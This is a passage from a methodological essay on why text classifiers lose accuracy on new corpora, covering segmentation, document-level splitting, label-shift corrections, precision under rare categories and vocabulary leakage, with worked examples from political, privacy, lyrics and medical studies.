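| Feng and Hirst, older segmenter | 85.7 | 75.4 | 10.3 | 12% |
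| Nguyen and colleagues | 50.2 | 46.6 | 3.6 | 7% |

(The three groups of researchers scored different things, so the scores are comparable only within a row.)

Braud, Lacroix and Søgaard (2017), in *Cross-lingual and cross-domain discourse segmentation of entire documents*, cite earlier work on discourse parsers that reported a drop of 12 to 14 per cent. They don't say whether this is a share of the score or a number of percentage points. If it is a share, it matches the larger losses in the table.

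In Feng and Hirst's test, using their own segmenter lowered the score for structure within sentences from 96.3 to 85.1, but the score for structure spanning several sentences only from 72.6 to 71.1. Bad boundaries therefore matter most to a classifier that labels small pieces.

A user with a new collection should probably expect larger losses than these. A segmenter is also a classifier, predicting at each word whether a new unit starts there, and its accuracy also drops on texts unlike its training data. Li and colleagues, and Feng and Hirst, trained their segmenters on the same collections their test texts came from. Braud and colleagues trained one on news and got an F1 of 89.5 on news. When they trained it on reviews, instruction manuals and other English texts instead, using news only to tune its settings, the F1 on news was 63.0. The drop is partly because corpora follow different rules.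 The English news corpus starts a new unit after "he said", and most of the other corpora they used do not. Braud and colleagues also point out that earlier tests of segmenters supplied the correct sentence and word boundaries, so the published scores were probably too high.

The question now also arises for reasoning traces, the text a language model writes while working through a problem. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) labelled each step of these traces by its role, such as reasoning, planning or reflection, partly to make the traces easier to monitor. A step is usually a sentence, but they cut "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two because the first half draws a conclusion and the second half plans a check.

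One of the researchers cut 31 traces into steps by hand. Pairs of annotators then labelled the same steps, and their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.885. The language models being compared for labelling more traces also received these steps, and the best reached an F1 of 0.865 on the labels. Neither figure reflects disagreement about what counts as a step.

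A language model both cut and labelled the next 1,260 traces. Where its cuts differed from a person's, 95.6 per cent of the differences were sentences that one had split and the other had left whole, and the model had done the splitting in about two thirds of those cases. Lee and colleagues compared the resulting structures by eye and judged that the differences did little harm. A person also corrected 30 of the automatically labelled traces, which gave an F1 of 0.909, but was told not to change the cuts, so the effect of the cutting on the label scores is still unmeasured. Feng and Hirst's result is a reason to measure it, because bad cuts can spoil the small pieces of a text even when its overall structure survives.

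### From short statements to whole speeches

In the manifesto study by Osnabrügge and colleagues, accuracy fell by about 13 points between the two corpora, but the size of the unit also changed, from short statements with one topic each to whole speeches. A member of parliament can thank the Speaker, discuss hospitals and taxes, and criticise the other party in a single speech, and the coder still had to give it one topic.

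Suppose a speech contains six statements about hospital waiting lists and four about the tax that would pay for shorter ones, and the coder decides that the speech is mainly about the tax. Even if a classifier labelled all ten statements correctly, a majority vote over them would label the speech "health", and the score for that speech would be 0 out of 1.

Their logistic regression has a similar problem when it classifies the whole speech at once, because a long digression can outweigh a short conclusion in its totals. But length can also help, since a statement of a dozen words may contain only one that points to a topic, while a speech entirely about hospitals contains dozens. The change of unit can therefore raise or lower accuracy, and the 13 points are the net result of both effects and of the changes in topics and vocabulary.

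### Scores that depend on exact boundaries

Some programs have to find and label the units at the same time. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) describes a tagger that finds names, addresses and other personal details so that they can be blacked out. It can be scored by exact labelled spans, where a prediction counts only if it starts and ends on the same characters as the annotator's span and has the same type. It can also be scored by character, counting how many of the characters that needed redacting the tagger marked and how many it marked needlessly.

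Exact-span and character scores can differ greatly for the same output. In one of Graehl's examples, the reference has "Amara" and "Bell" as two spans, but a language model marked "Amara Bell" as one. The model matched neither reference span exactly, so its exact-span F1 is 0. It marked all nine letters plus the space between the names, so its character-level recall is 1, precision is 0.9 and F1 is 0.95. Over 61 English documents, the same model scored 78.0 per cent by exact spans and 97.2 per cent by characters. Graehl found that much of the disagreement was about where to divide the text into spans.

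An earlier version of Graehl's own tagger scored 52.5 per cent on exact labelled spans and 76.6 per cent on characters for the same 374 sentences in 20 languages. Boundary errors don't explain all of that 24-point gap, because the exact score also requires the right type, while the character score ignores it.

A tagger can raise its exact score by learning the habits of one set of annotators, such as whether they count the full stop after an identity number as part of the number. Graehl built a small add-on that moves the ends of the tagger's spans by at most one character. Trained on documents from three clinical and legal collections, it raised the exact score on other documents from the same collections from 80.0 to 86.4 per cent. With a later version of the tagger and hand-annotated texts in seven languages, a similar add-on made almost no difference (87.87 per cent without it, 87.80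 with it, ignoring type). For comparison, the people who annotated 274 court cases for one of the three collections agreed with each other at 82.6 per cent on exact labelled spans.

The tagger scored 86.4 per cent on its own collections but 42.5 per cent on new judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, even though its training data already included cases from that court. Graehl suspected that differences between the labelling schemes contributed most, ahead of document type and a shortage of training data, but did not test the three separately. Scoring both sets by characters as well would show how much of the 44-point gap comes from wrong boundaries and types, and how much from personal details the tagger missed altogether.

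### Sentences of one document on both sides of the split

Small units create another problem if the developer shuffles them before splitting them into training and test sets. Suppose a speech about a dam yields ten sentences, all labelled economy, and the developer holds out a random 20 per cent of all sentences. If one of the ten is held out, the chance that the other nine are too is 0.2⁹, about one in two million. Even for a speech of three sentences, the chance that all the others are held out is only 4 per cent. Nearly every test sentence therefore shares its speaker, its subject, the coder's reading of the speech and any repeated phrases with a training sentence, so the classifier can do well by recognising the speech.

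The remedy is to split the corpus at random by document, so that all the units of a document are on the same side. The news corpus that Feng and Hirst used is split this way, with 347 articles for training and 38 others for testing. If many of the documents come from the same people or websites, the developer should also keep each source's documents together, as Bledsoe did with his 50 writers.

Trautmann and colleagues used the first 70 per cent of each topic's sentences for training and the last 20 per cent for testing. This rule doesn't ensure that sentences from the same web page stay together. Their best model scored 0.724 on finding and labelling arguments, higher than the 0.709 that three trained annotators got when scored against each other. It scored 0.649 on two topics absent from training. Shared web pages may have helped the model on the familiar topics, but so would having trained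 on those topics, and these scores can't separate the two effects.

Splitting by document also fails if the collection contains copies, so duplicates have to be removed before the split. Graehl had an evaluation set of 7,000 records with only 3,212 distinct texts, and some texts appeared in both the part used to choose the tagger's cut-off and the part used to score it. Graehl dropped the set from the main comparison.

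### Recutting the gold texts

A researcher can measure how much of a gap comes from segmentation by keeping the classifier and the hand-made labels fixed, cutting the gold texts differently, and scoring again. Li and colleagues and Feng and Hirst did this by changing the units they gave to an unchanged parser. Trautmann and colleagues tested sentence boundaries by joining all the sentences on a topic end to end and moving a 45-word window along the result one word at a time, so that most windows contained parts of several sentences.

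They tried this on two models, one trained on a single label per sentence and the other on a label for each word. The scores below are for the two topics absent from training. The word score compares labels word by word. In the argument score, a predicted argument counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the true one is more than half the length of the longer of the two.

| Training labels | Score (F1) | Correct sentence boundaries | No boundaries |
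|---|---|---|---|
| One per sentence | Arguments | 0.473 | 0.154 |
| One per sentence | Words | 0.544 | 0.452 |
| One per sentence | Sentences | 0.602 | 0.473 |
| One per word | Arguments | 0.649 | 0.538 |
| One per word | Words | 0.620 | 0.562 |
| One per word | Sentences | 0.610 | 0.449 |

The model with sentence labels lost two thirds of its argument score. It fell to 0.154, well below the 0.379 that a program labelling everything as "no argument" got in the original test, where it earned credit for every sentence without an argument. The model with word labels lost much less on arguments and words. But its sentence score fell by 0.161, more than the other model's, so Trautmann and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that it doesn't depend on correct sentence boundaries. The test is also harsher than ordinary use, because a real segmenter misses only some boundaries and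 neighbouring sentences in a real document belong together.

When a researcher recuts the texts, the labels have to move with the cuts. If each new piece gets its own label, the mix of categories changes along with the boundaries. For example, Trautmann and colleagues' 4,500 sentences with an argument contain 4,973 arguments, and about 30 per cent of the words in those sentences belong to no argument. It is safer to have annotators label the words once, at the finest cut anyone will need, and to score every version against those labels. The versions then differ only in the pieces that the classifier receives.

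For the manifesto classifier, this would mean having annotators label each statement in a sample of the New Zealand speeches. The researcher would run the classifier on the separate statements and again on the whole speeches, each time assigning every word the label of the statement or speech it came from. The researcher would then compare both results with the annotators' labels. If the classifier does much better on separate statements, cutting new speeches into statements before classifying them would recover part of the lost accuracy without retraining.

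## When training and test data have the same mix of categories

A random split gives the test set nearly the same mix of categories as the training set, but a target corpus usually has a different one.

### Accuracy as a weighted average of recalls

Accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by the categories' shares of the data. If category $c$ has share $p_c$ in the source corpus and recall $r_c$, a fraction $p_c r_c$ of all texts both belong to $c$ and receive the label $c$, and adding up these fractions gives

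$$A = \sum_c p_c\, r_c.$$

If the target corpus has shares $q_c$ and the recalls stay the same, accuracy changes by $\sum_c (q_c - p_c)\, r_c$.

The invented classifier for parliamentary sentences had recalls of 0.90 on economy, 0.80 on health and 0.40 on defence, and an accuracy of 0.835. On committee minutes where 30 per cent of the sentences concern the economy, 20 per cent health and 50 per cent defence, its accuracy would be 0.27 + 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.63. That is about 20 points lower, even though its recall on each category is unchanged. On a corpus with 95 per cent economy, 4 per cent health and 1 per cent defence, its accuracy would be 0.89. Depending on the mix, its accuracy can be anywhere from 0.40, its lowest recall, to 0.90, its highest.

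The recalls themselves partly reflect the training mix. For an ambiguous sentence in a corpus that is mostly about the economy, "economy" is usually the best guess, and training rewards that guess. This raises recall on economy and lowers it on the other two categories, which suits the source corpus but not the committee.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies the same weighting to tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. A failure rate of 1 per cent leads to many more harmful answers in a common category of harm than in a rare one, but a plain benchmark score doesn't reflect that. For each category, the researchers multiplied the share of requests a chatbot did not refuse by the category's share of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They offer the result as a rough guide to where the risk is. This estimate relies on the chatbot refusing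 real requests about as often as benchmark ones.

### Reweighting the manifesto results

Osnabrügge and colleagues report the number of test texts and the recall for each of their 44 narrow topics, both for the 28,853 held-out manifesto statements and for the 4,165 New Zealand speeches. With these figures, we can separate the effect of the topic mix from the effect of lower recall. Multiplying each topic's manifesto recall by its number of speeches and adding up the results gives about 2,028 correct predictions, or an accuracy of 0.487. The classifier would have reached this accuracy on the speeches if it had recognised every topic as well as it did in the manifestos. Its accuracy fell 12.8 points, from 0.538 on the manifestos to 0.410 on the speeches. By this calculation, 5.1 of those points come from the change in topic mix and 7.7 from lower recall within topics.

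The different mix lowered accuracy because topics that the classifier recognised well make up a smaller share of the speeches. Welfare state expansion fell from 13.2 to 8.8 per cent of the texts, and technology and infrastructure from 7.5 to 2.7 per cent. The classifier's recall on manifestos was above 0.70 for both. Texts with no topic, which it almost never recognised, rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per cent.

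The reverse calculation applies the recalls measured on speeches to the topic shares of the manifestos. It covers only 42 topics, because two, European Union and Marxist analysis, never occur in the speeches.

| | Topic shares of the manifestos | Topic shares of the speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls on manifestos | 0.538 | 0.487 |
| Recalls on speeches | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Now the mix explains only 1 point and lower recall explains nearly 12. Most of the disagreement comes from one topic, political authority, which covers statements about parties' competence, such as "We can't afford another dose of Labour". It made up 3.5 per cent of the manifesto statements and 18.6 per cent of the speeches. Its recall was below average in the manifestos (0.460) but well above average in the speeches (0.570), so increasing its share lowers accuracy if we use the manifesto recall and raises it if we use the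 speech recall.

The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa introduced this kind of decomposition in 1955. A common compromise is to average the two orders, which here gives about 3 points for the mix and 10 for recall. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) makes the general point that attributing a drop in performance to its causes requires first specifying how each part of the data could have changed. There is therefore no single correct split, and anyone who reports one should say which order it uses. The first order needs only the topic shares from the target corpus, not the recalls, so a researcher can use it to predict accuracy before checking any predictions. It is also less noisy, because the second order relies on recalls for ten topics that have only 55 speeches between them, and the classifier got none of those speeches right.

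Attributing the 5 points to the mix assumes that recall on each topic would have stayed the same if only the shares had changed. The unit of coding also changed. A coder who must give a whole speech one topic may choose political authority for a speech that mixes policy with attacks on the other side, so part of the change in the shares may come from segmentation. The remaining 7.7 points cover everything else that differs between the corpora, including vocabulary and the coders' habits.

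### Precision falls when a category is rare

The mix has a much larger effect on precision. Suppose a category makes up a share $\pi$ of the texts. The classifier finds a fraction $R$ of its members (the recall) and wrongly flags a fraction $F$ of all other texts (the false-positive rate). Correct flags then make up $\pi R$ of all texts and false ones $(1-\pi)F$, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

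With a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, 10,000 texts give:

| Share of the category | Members found | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 0.95 | 92.5% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 0.67 | 94.5% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 0.15 | 95.0% |

When members become rarer, accuracy rises slightly because the classifier labels 95 per cent of non-members correctly and only 90 per cent of members, but precision falls sharply. If members made up 1 per cent of the data, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.01 to give a precision of even 0.5 at the same recall.

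In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured this on one detector in three settings. The detector looks for sudden moves in the price of a stock-market future to identify when important US economic news came out. Official records show which of its detections were real.

| Where the detector looked | Candidates | Share that were real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates on the central bank's meeting calendar | 140 | 100% | 1.00 |
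| First Friday of each month (jobs figures) | 200 | 82% | 0.91 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month (inflation figures) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 0.18 |

The measured precision in the third setting was 0.183, whereas averaging the first two precisions would predict 0.955. The formula gives 0.177, but this is more a check on the arithmetic than a forecast because it uses the third setting's own recall. Huang and colleagues argue that recall and the false-positive rate carry over from one setting to another while precision does not. Their counts only partly support this, since recall was 0.90 on the central bank's calendar and about 0.67 in the other two settings.

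The first setting is also a weak test because every candidate in it was real. The detector could not produce a false positive, so its precision of 1.00 gives no information about its false-positive rate. The same problem affects any test set made up almost entirely of the category of interest.

A change in the mix of categories can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images, and an ensemble of several detectors did better on the benchmark than a single detector called AIDE-ProGAN. But if 1 per cent of the images in a stream are AI-generated, the single detector has a precision of 0.565 and the ensemble 0.128, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

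### Song lyrics and balanced training data

Developers often train on equal numbers of each category so that the classifier sees enough of the rare ones. Smith, Ho and Laux (2026), in *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, did this for four psychological needs that a song's narrator may express, such as seeking recognition from others. Language models labelled the lyrics several times, and the researchers kept the labels that at least two runs agreed on. For each need, they trained a classifier on 800 lyrics from a balanced set and held out 200 for testing. Held-out accuracy ranged from 0.685 for seeking recognition to 0.740 for self-esteem.

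They also tested the classifiers on 1,572 lyrics with labels that people had validated, in which the needs occurred at their natural rates. (The last two columns below follow from the published recalls, precisions and counts.)

| Need | Share of the new lyrics | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Precision if the share were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking belonging | 63.3% | 0.969 | 0.679 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
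| Self-control | 41.6% | 0.928 | 0.447 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Self-esteem | 31.9% | 0.559 | 0.524 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Seeking recognition | 14.0% | 0.886 | 0.207 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The classifier for seeking recognition flagged about 940 lyrics, about 195 of them correctly. Its accuracy was only 0.51, while always answering "no" would have scored 0.86. But its balanced accuracy was 0.67, just below the 0.685 on the held-out lyrics, so nearly all of the apparent drop in performance comes from the change in the mix of categories.

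Seeking belonging has the highest precision in the table, but mostly because the need is so common. Flagging every lyric for it would have given a precision of 0.633. To remove the effect of the mix, Opitz suggests calculating precision as if all categories were equally common, as in the last column. On that measure self-esteem comes first, and seeking belonging falls behind seeking recognition. The natural precision is still the figure to use for estimating how many flagged lyrics will be wrong in practice.

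Balanced accuracy also fell for seeking belonging and self-control, from 0.70 to 0.59 and 0.56 respectively. The mix of categories can't explain these drops, but the change from machine labels to human-validated ones may be part of the reason.

### Reweighting the probabilities

Most classifiers produce a probability for each category and predict the most probable one. If a researcher knows the shares in the target corpus, correcting these probabilities takes one line of arithmetic and no retraining. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text $x$ belongs to category $c$ is proportional to the share of $c$ times the probability that a text from $c$ looks like $x$. If the second factor is the same in both corpora, only the shares need replacing:

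$$q(c\mid x) = \frac{\dfrac{q_c}{p_c}\,p(c\mid x)}{\sum_k \dfrac{q_k}{p_k}\,p(k\mid x)}.$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the classifier's original output and $q(c \mid x)$ is the corrected one. The denominator only makes the corrected probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the classifier gives a sentence from the committee's minutes probabilities of 0.60 for economy, 0.10 for health and 0.30 for defence. The ratios of new to old shares are 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, 0.20/0.15 = 1.33 and 0.50/0.10 = 5. Multiplying the probabilities by these ratios gives 0.24, 0.13 and 1.50. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.13, 0.07 and 0.80, so the prediction changes from economy to defence.

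In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker tested this formula on artificial data with two categories. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of each, then varied the first category's share of the test data from 10 to 90 per cent. When that share was 10 per cent, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1 to 94.0 per cent, and when it was 90 per cent, from 88.5 to 92.0. At 50 per cent, the test data had the same mix as the training data, and accuracy stayed at 87.0.

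### Estimating the new shares without labels

Usually nobody knows the shares in the target corpus. Counting the classifier's predictions gives a biased answer, but the bias is predictable if the error rates are known. With two categories, the classifier flags a fraction $f = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$ of the texts, and solving for the share gives

$$\pi = \frac{f - F}{R - F}.$$

If the detector with recall 0.90 and false-positive rate 0.05 flags 13.5 per cent of a new corpus, the estimated share of positives is (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 10 per cent. With more categories, each has its own equation, and the coefficients come from the confusion matrix on held-out source texts.

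Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proved in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that these estimates approach the true shares as the data grow. They also noted that epidemiologists had used a forerunner of the method in 1966. In their example, a program is trained to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays in August, when 0.1 per cent of patients have it. In January the program diagnoses pneumonia in 5 per cent of patients. The true rate is probably higher, because a program trained on so few cases tends to classify uncertain X-rays as negative.

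The method works only if each category looks the same in both corpora, every category in the target occurs in the training data, and the confusion matrix is invertible, which means that the classifier can tell the categories apart. The method gets less reliable as the classifier gets worse at telling them apart. Osnabrügge and colleagues' classifier, for example, recognised only 2.6 per cent of the statements on economic goals, and they note that it tends to label such statements as economic growth. A count of its predictions would contain little information about how common economic goals are in a new corpus.

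Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the probabilities instead of the predicted categories. It starts from the training shares, corrects every text's probabilities with the formula above, averages the corrected probabilities to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. This is an instance of the EM algorithm, a general method for estimating unobserved quantities. In their experiment five rounds were enough. When the true share was 10 per cent, this method gave an estimate of 14.7 per cent and the confusion-matrix method gave 18.1. Both estimates were too close to the training share of 50 per cent, but correcting with them still gave accuracies of 93.6 and 93.1 per cent, against 94.0 with the true shares.

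The iterative method needs roughly accurate probabilities, whereas the confusion matrix needs only the predictions. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) reports that iterative methods can do worse than the confusion matrix when researchers treat the classifier's outputs as true probabilities.

### Moving the threshold

With two categories, reweighting amounts to moving the cut-off above which the classifier labels a text "yes", because a change in the categories' shares adds the same constant to the log-odds of every text, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows. The odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". If a classifier was trained on balanced data and the category makes up 14 per cent of the new corpus, the odds of every text shrink by a factor of 0.86/0.14, or about 6. A text then needs an original probability of at least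 0.86, instead of 0.5, to count as a "yes". That would be the cut-off for seeking recognition in the lyrics, if the classifier's probabilities were accurate. The order of the texts stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change. The higher cut-off only lowers recall somewhat and reduces false alarms.

A threshold fitted on data with the wrong mix of categories can make a classifier useless. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety filter that flags texts about crime, hate, self-harm, sex and vulgarity. Its developers first fitted the thresholds on a benchmark of 520 adversarial texts, of which 505 were about crime and none were safe. The filter scored well on that benchmark, but it flagged every safe text as crime. The developers then refitted the thresholds, without retraining the model, on data where more than a third of the texts were safe. This fixed the false alarms, but the filter's macro-F1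 on the adversarial benchmark fell to 0.496, below a rival filter's 0.619. They found no setting that both beat the rival there and kept false alarms low.

The best threshold for labelling single texts is often not the best one for counting them. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, used a classifier to count how often news articles and party manifestos appeal to each of 19 values, such as security or achievement. With the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier found 39 per cent too few mentions, and with a threshold chosen to maximise macro-F1, it found 28 per cent too many. They then set a threshold for each value so that the classifier labelled it as often as the annotators had in a separate sample. Missed mentions and false alarms then cancelled out, the total came within 1 per cent of the true total, and macro-F1 was no lower than with the second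 threshold. This worked because the test texts had nearly the same mix of values as the sample. For single languages, where the mix differed from the sample's, the totals were off by 16.5 per cent on average.

### When a category looks different in the new corpus

All these corrections assume label shift, which means that the categories' shares differ between the two corpora but the texts within each category look the same. This is most plausible when the category causes the text or measurement, as a disease causes symptoms. But Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, point out that the assumption can fail even then. During the COVID-19 epidemic the share of positive patients changed, but so did the treatments, the patients' ages and the virus itself. Newer methods such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still make this assumption.

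Yeste and Rosso's data show how badly the correction can go wrong when the assumption fails. For a value they call "Universalism: concern", the classifier found 55 per cent of the manifesto sentences that expressed it and wrongly flagged 8.1 per cent of the others. In news, the rates were 41 and 2.8 per cent. If no manifesto sentence expressed the value, the classifier would still flag 8.1 per cent of them. Correcting that figure with the error rates from news would give an estimate of (0.081 − 0.028) / (0.41 − 0.028), or 14 per cent, when the true share was zero.

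Yeste and Rosso measured the error rates on both genres together, but about 90 per cent of the sentences came from news. The correction turned a true difference of 10.2 points between manifestos and news into one of 30.4. Across all 19 values, the corrected counts and the iterative method exaggerated such differences by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9. The uncorrected counts were about right because two errors happened to cancel out. Measuring the error rates separately for each genre removed the bias but left very noisy estimates. Correcting each group with its own annotated documents worked better.

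A correction can help even when the assumption doesn't hold exactly. Garg and colleagues tested methods for adapting classifiers on 560 pairs of source and target data. The texts or images within each category differed naturally between source and target, and the researchers also varied the categories' shares. Balancing the categories during training and reweighting the final classifier with estimated shares often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the shares had changed a lot, and made less than half a point of difference when they hadn't changed. On the language data sets, the best approach overall was to train on the source data alone and reweight the classifier. How well the estimated shares worked depended on how the texts or images within each category had changed, and Garg and colleagues have no theory that predicts this.

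The assumption fails for the manifesto classifier. From manifestos to speeches, its recall rose from 0.460 to 0.570 on political authority and fell from 0.704 to 0.398 on technology and infrastructure. Under label shift, both recalls would have stayed the same apart from chance variation, so reweighting by topic shares could close at most part of the gap.

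## When the test uses words the training data already covers

The change in topic mix explained less than half of the manifesto classifier's drop in performance on New Zealand speeches. The rest came from lower recall within topics. Vocabulary is a likely cause, since members of parliament use words that manifestos lack. A random split hides this problem because the test texts come from the same documents as the training texts and share most of their words.

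### Phrases without a weight

Osnabrügge and colleagues built their classifier's vocabulary from the manifestos alone. They removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", changed capitals to lower case, and counted every remaining word and every sequence of two or three words. They kept the 19,734 words and phrases that occurred in at least 10 statements but no more than 40 per cent of all statements.

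For each text, the classifier computes a number $x_j$ for every phrase $j$ on the list. The number is zero if the text lacks the phrase, and otherwise it is larger for phrases that are rare in manifestos. The score of topic $k$ is

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,x_j,$$

where the weights $w_{kj}$ and the constant $b_k$ come from training, and the topic with the highest score wins. A phrase found only in speeches has no place in this sum, so it cannot change any score.

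Suppose that "budget" is the only listed word in the invented sentence "The frigate refit has blown the budget". It adds 2.0 to the score for economy and nothing to defence. "Frigate" might have added 3.0 to defence, but it has no weight, so the classifier predicts economy. If a text contains no listed phrase, its scores depend only on the constants, so every such text gets the same topic, usually one that was common in training.

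Held-out statements can also contain phrases missing from the list, but apart from the very common phrases dropped on purpose, each of these occurs in fewer than 10 of the 115,410 manifesto statements. In the speeches, a missing phrase can be as common as "frigate" in a naval debate.

Some phrases missing from the training data don't matter, such as "Mr Speaker", which opens many speeches but doesn't indicate their topic. A phrase the classifier has learned a weight for can also mislead it. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, give the example of "kill", which mostly marks unsafe prompts in training data but also occurs in "How to kill a computer process?" Counting unknown words misses such errors, so Osnabrügge and colleagues also compare how each topic is worded in the two corpora.

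### What subword models change

BERT and similar models split unfamiliar words into shorter pieces that they know, so every word gives them some input. For example, "superannuitant", a New Zealand word for a pensioner, might become "super", "annu" and "itant". These models have also learned from large amounts of unlabelled text in which "frigate" often occurs near "navy". If the labelled data link "navy" to defence, the model can extend the link to "frigate".

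Even a pretrained model such as BERT has to learn the link between words and categories from labelled examples, and the pieces into which it splits an acronym or a surname carry little meaning. In the manifesto study by Aßenmacher and colleagues, BERT's gap was as large as the logistic regression's. If most of the gap had come from phrases for which the logistic regression had no weight, BERT should have closed a good part of it.

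Subword models can also react to changes in spelling that a human reader would ignore. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the national language of Rwanda, by urgency. In a test on 200 messages, capitalisation changed the predicted urgency of 31.5 per cent, and a single typing error changed 21.0 per cent. Removing punctuation changed 5.0 per cent, and extra spaces changed none.

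The training data contained no capitalised rows and no typing errors, which may be the reason. Bayizere gives two other possible explanations. The model's tokenizer, which cuts words into pieces, treats capitals as different characters. The model was also never more than 55 per cent confident in the most urgent category, so a small change could easily alter its prediction. The percentages are rough because the 200 messages came from only nine source sentences.

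Bayizere once loaded the model without its tokenizer files. The software raised no error and used a vocabulary of five entries, so every word became "unknown". The model gave every message the same prediction, with probabilities that looked normal.

### Two measures of coverage

The out-of-vocabulary rate is the share of words in the test texts that never occur in the training data (or, for a word-count classifier, that are not on its list). An average over the whole test set can hide a category with poor coverage. Suppose the 200 parliamentary sentences from the first section contain 20 words each:

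| Category | Words in test sentences | Unknown words | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| Health | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Defence | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| All | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |

The overall rate of 5 per cent looks harmless, but one word in five is unknown in the defence sentences.

Researchers also report the share of texts that contain at least one unknown word, but this share rises with text length, so it is a poor way to compare sentences with speeches. If 5 per cent of words are unknown and spread evenly, a text of 20 words contains at least one with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$, and a speech of 400 words almost certainly does.

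The same improvement can also change the two rates by different amounts. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) used notes on cockpit display repairs to compare GloVe, a general-purpose set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), with vectors trained on aviation documents. The aviation vectors roughly halved the share of unknown words, while the share of notes with at least one unknown word fell from 65.9 to 13.9 per cent.

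The second measure is the highest overlap between a test text and any training text. A common way to calculate overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. For example, the test sentence "the navy must give up a frigate" and the training sentence "the navy will not give up a frigate" share six words and contain nine distinct words between them, so their index is 6/9 = 0.67. The researcher repeats this for every training sentence and keeps the highest value.

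Ihshaish and colleagues applied this measure to 16,626 reports of vehicle recalls in the United States, which manufacturers often write from templates. They had already kept reports with an identical text on the same side of the split. Even so, 39.5 per cent of the held-out reports had a near-duplicate in the training data, defined as an index of at least 0.80 in one of three text fields.

When a new split kept near-duplicates together, the macro-F1 of a word-count classifier on the description of the defect fell from 0.816 to 0.767. The new split also changed the mix of categories, which caused part of the drop, so the near-duplicates probably added less than five points to the original score.

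### Test texts built on training phrases

Jaccard overlap can be low even when a test text repeats the decisive phrase from a training text. If two texts of 20 distinct words share only a seven-word phrase, their Jaccard overlap is 7 / (20 + 20 − 7) = 0.21. A classifier that has memorised the phrase and its label will still classify the test text correctly.

In the first version of Bayizere's corpus, a program made a million rows in four languages by wrapping 184 symptom phrases in different greetings, time expressions and closing lines. Each row got the label of its phrase. One of the two test sets contained 114,321 rows. None of them occurred word for word in the training data, but every one contained a symptom phrase that did. The file describing the split had recorded this overlap from the start, but people had read only the two checks that came out at zero. Bayizere doesn't report how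 much the overlap raised the score, but in principle a table of phrases and their labels would have been enough to get every row right.

The second version used 165 phrases, all in Kinyarwanda, and held out whole phrases. If one phrase contained another, both went to the same side of the split. This rule still missed pairs in which a patient and a relative describe the same symptoms. The Kinyarwanda for "I have a fever and a rash all over my body" and its third-person version share four of ten distinct words, an index of 0.40, far below Bayizere's 0.85 threshold for near-duplicates. Grouping such pairs required the author's record of which phrases expressed the same complaint. Anyone who receives only a plain list of texts lacks that record, including when a language model has paraphrased the training data from a few hundred originals.

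Test vocabulary can also leak through a tool, such as a lexicon, rather than through the training texts. Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, trained a program to analyse the grammar of 160 inventories of goods from medieval Marseille, written in Latin mixed with Occitan. To find each word's dictionary form, or lemma, the program first looks the word up in a lexicon and guesses only if the word is missing.

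Pizzorno had compiled the lexicon from the whole corpus, including the 200 sentences of the gold standard, so 61 of its 5,315 entries came only from those sentences. Removing them reduced the share of gold-standard words whose lemma the program could look up from 95.5 to 90.2 per cent. Leaving them in would have raised the lemma score by 2.4 to 3.8 points, depending on the model. This gain is smaller than the 5.3-point drop in coverage because the program predicts some of the missing lemmas correctly. A score that requires both correct lemmas and correct grammatical links would have risen by 0.8 to 3.7 points, and no other score by more than 0.1.

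### Collecting texts by keyword

Some categories are so rare that a random sample would contain almost no examples of them. Researchers then often search a collection for keywords and label what they find. If they split these texts into training and test data, both parts leave out examples that contain none of the keywords.

Suppose 1,000 texts in a collection of 10,000 belong to a category, and 600 of them contain a keyword. A classifier trained on the search results finds 90 per cent of the members in the held-out part. If it finds only 30 per cent of the 400 members without a keyword, its recall on the whole collection is

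$$\frac{0.90\times600 + 0.30\times400}{1{,}000} = 0.66.$$

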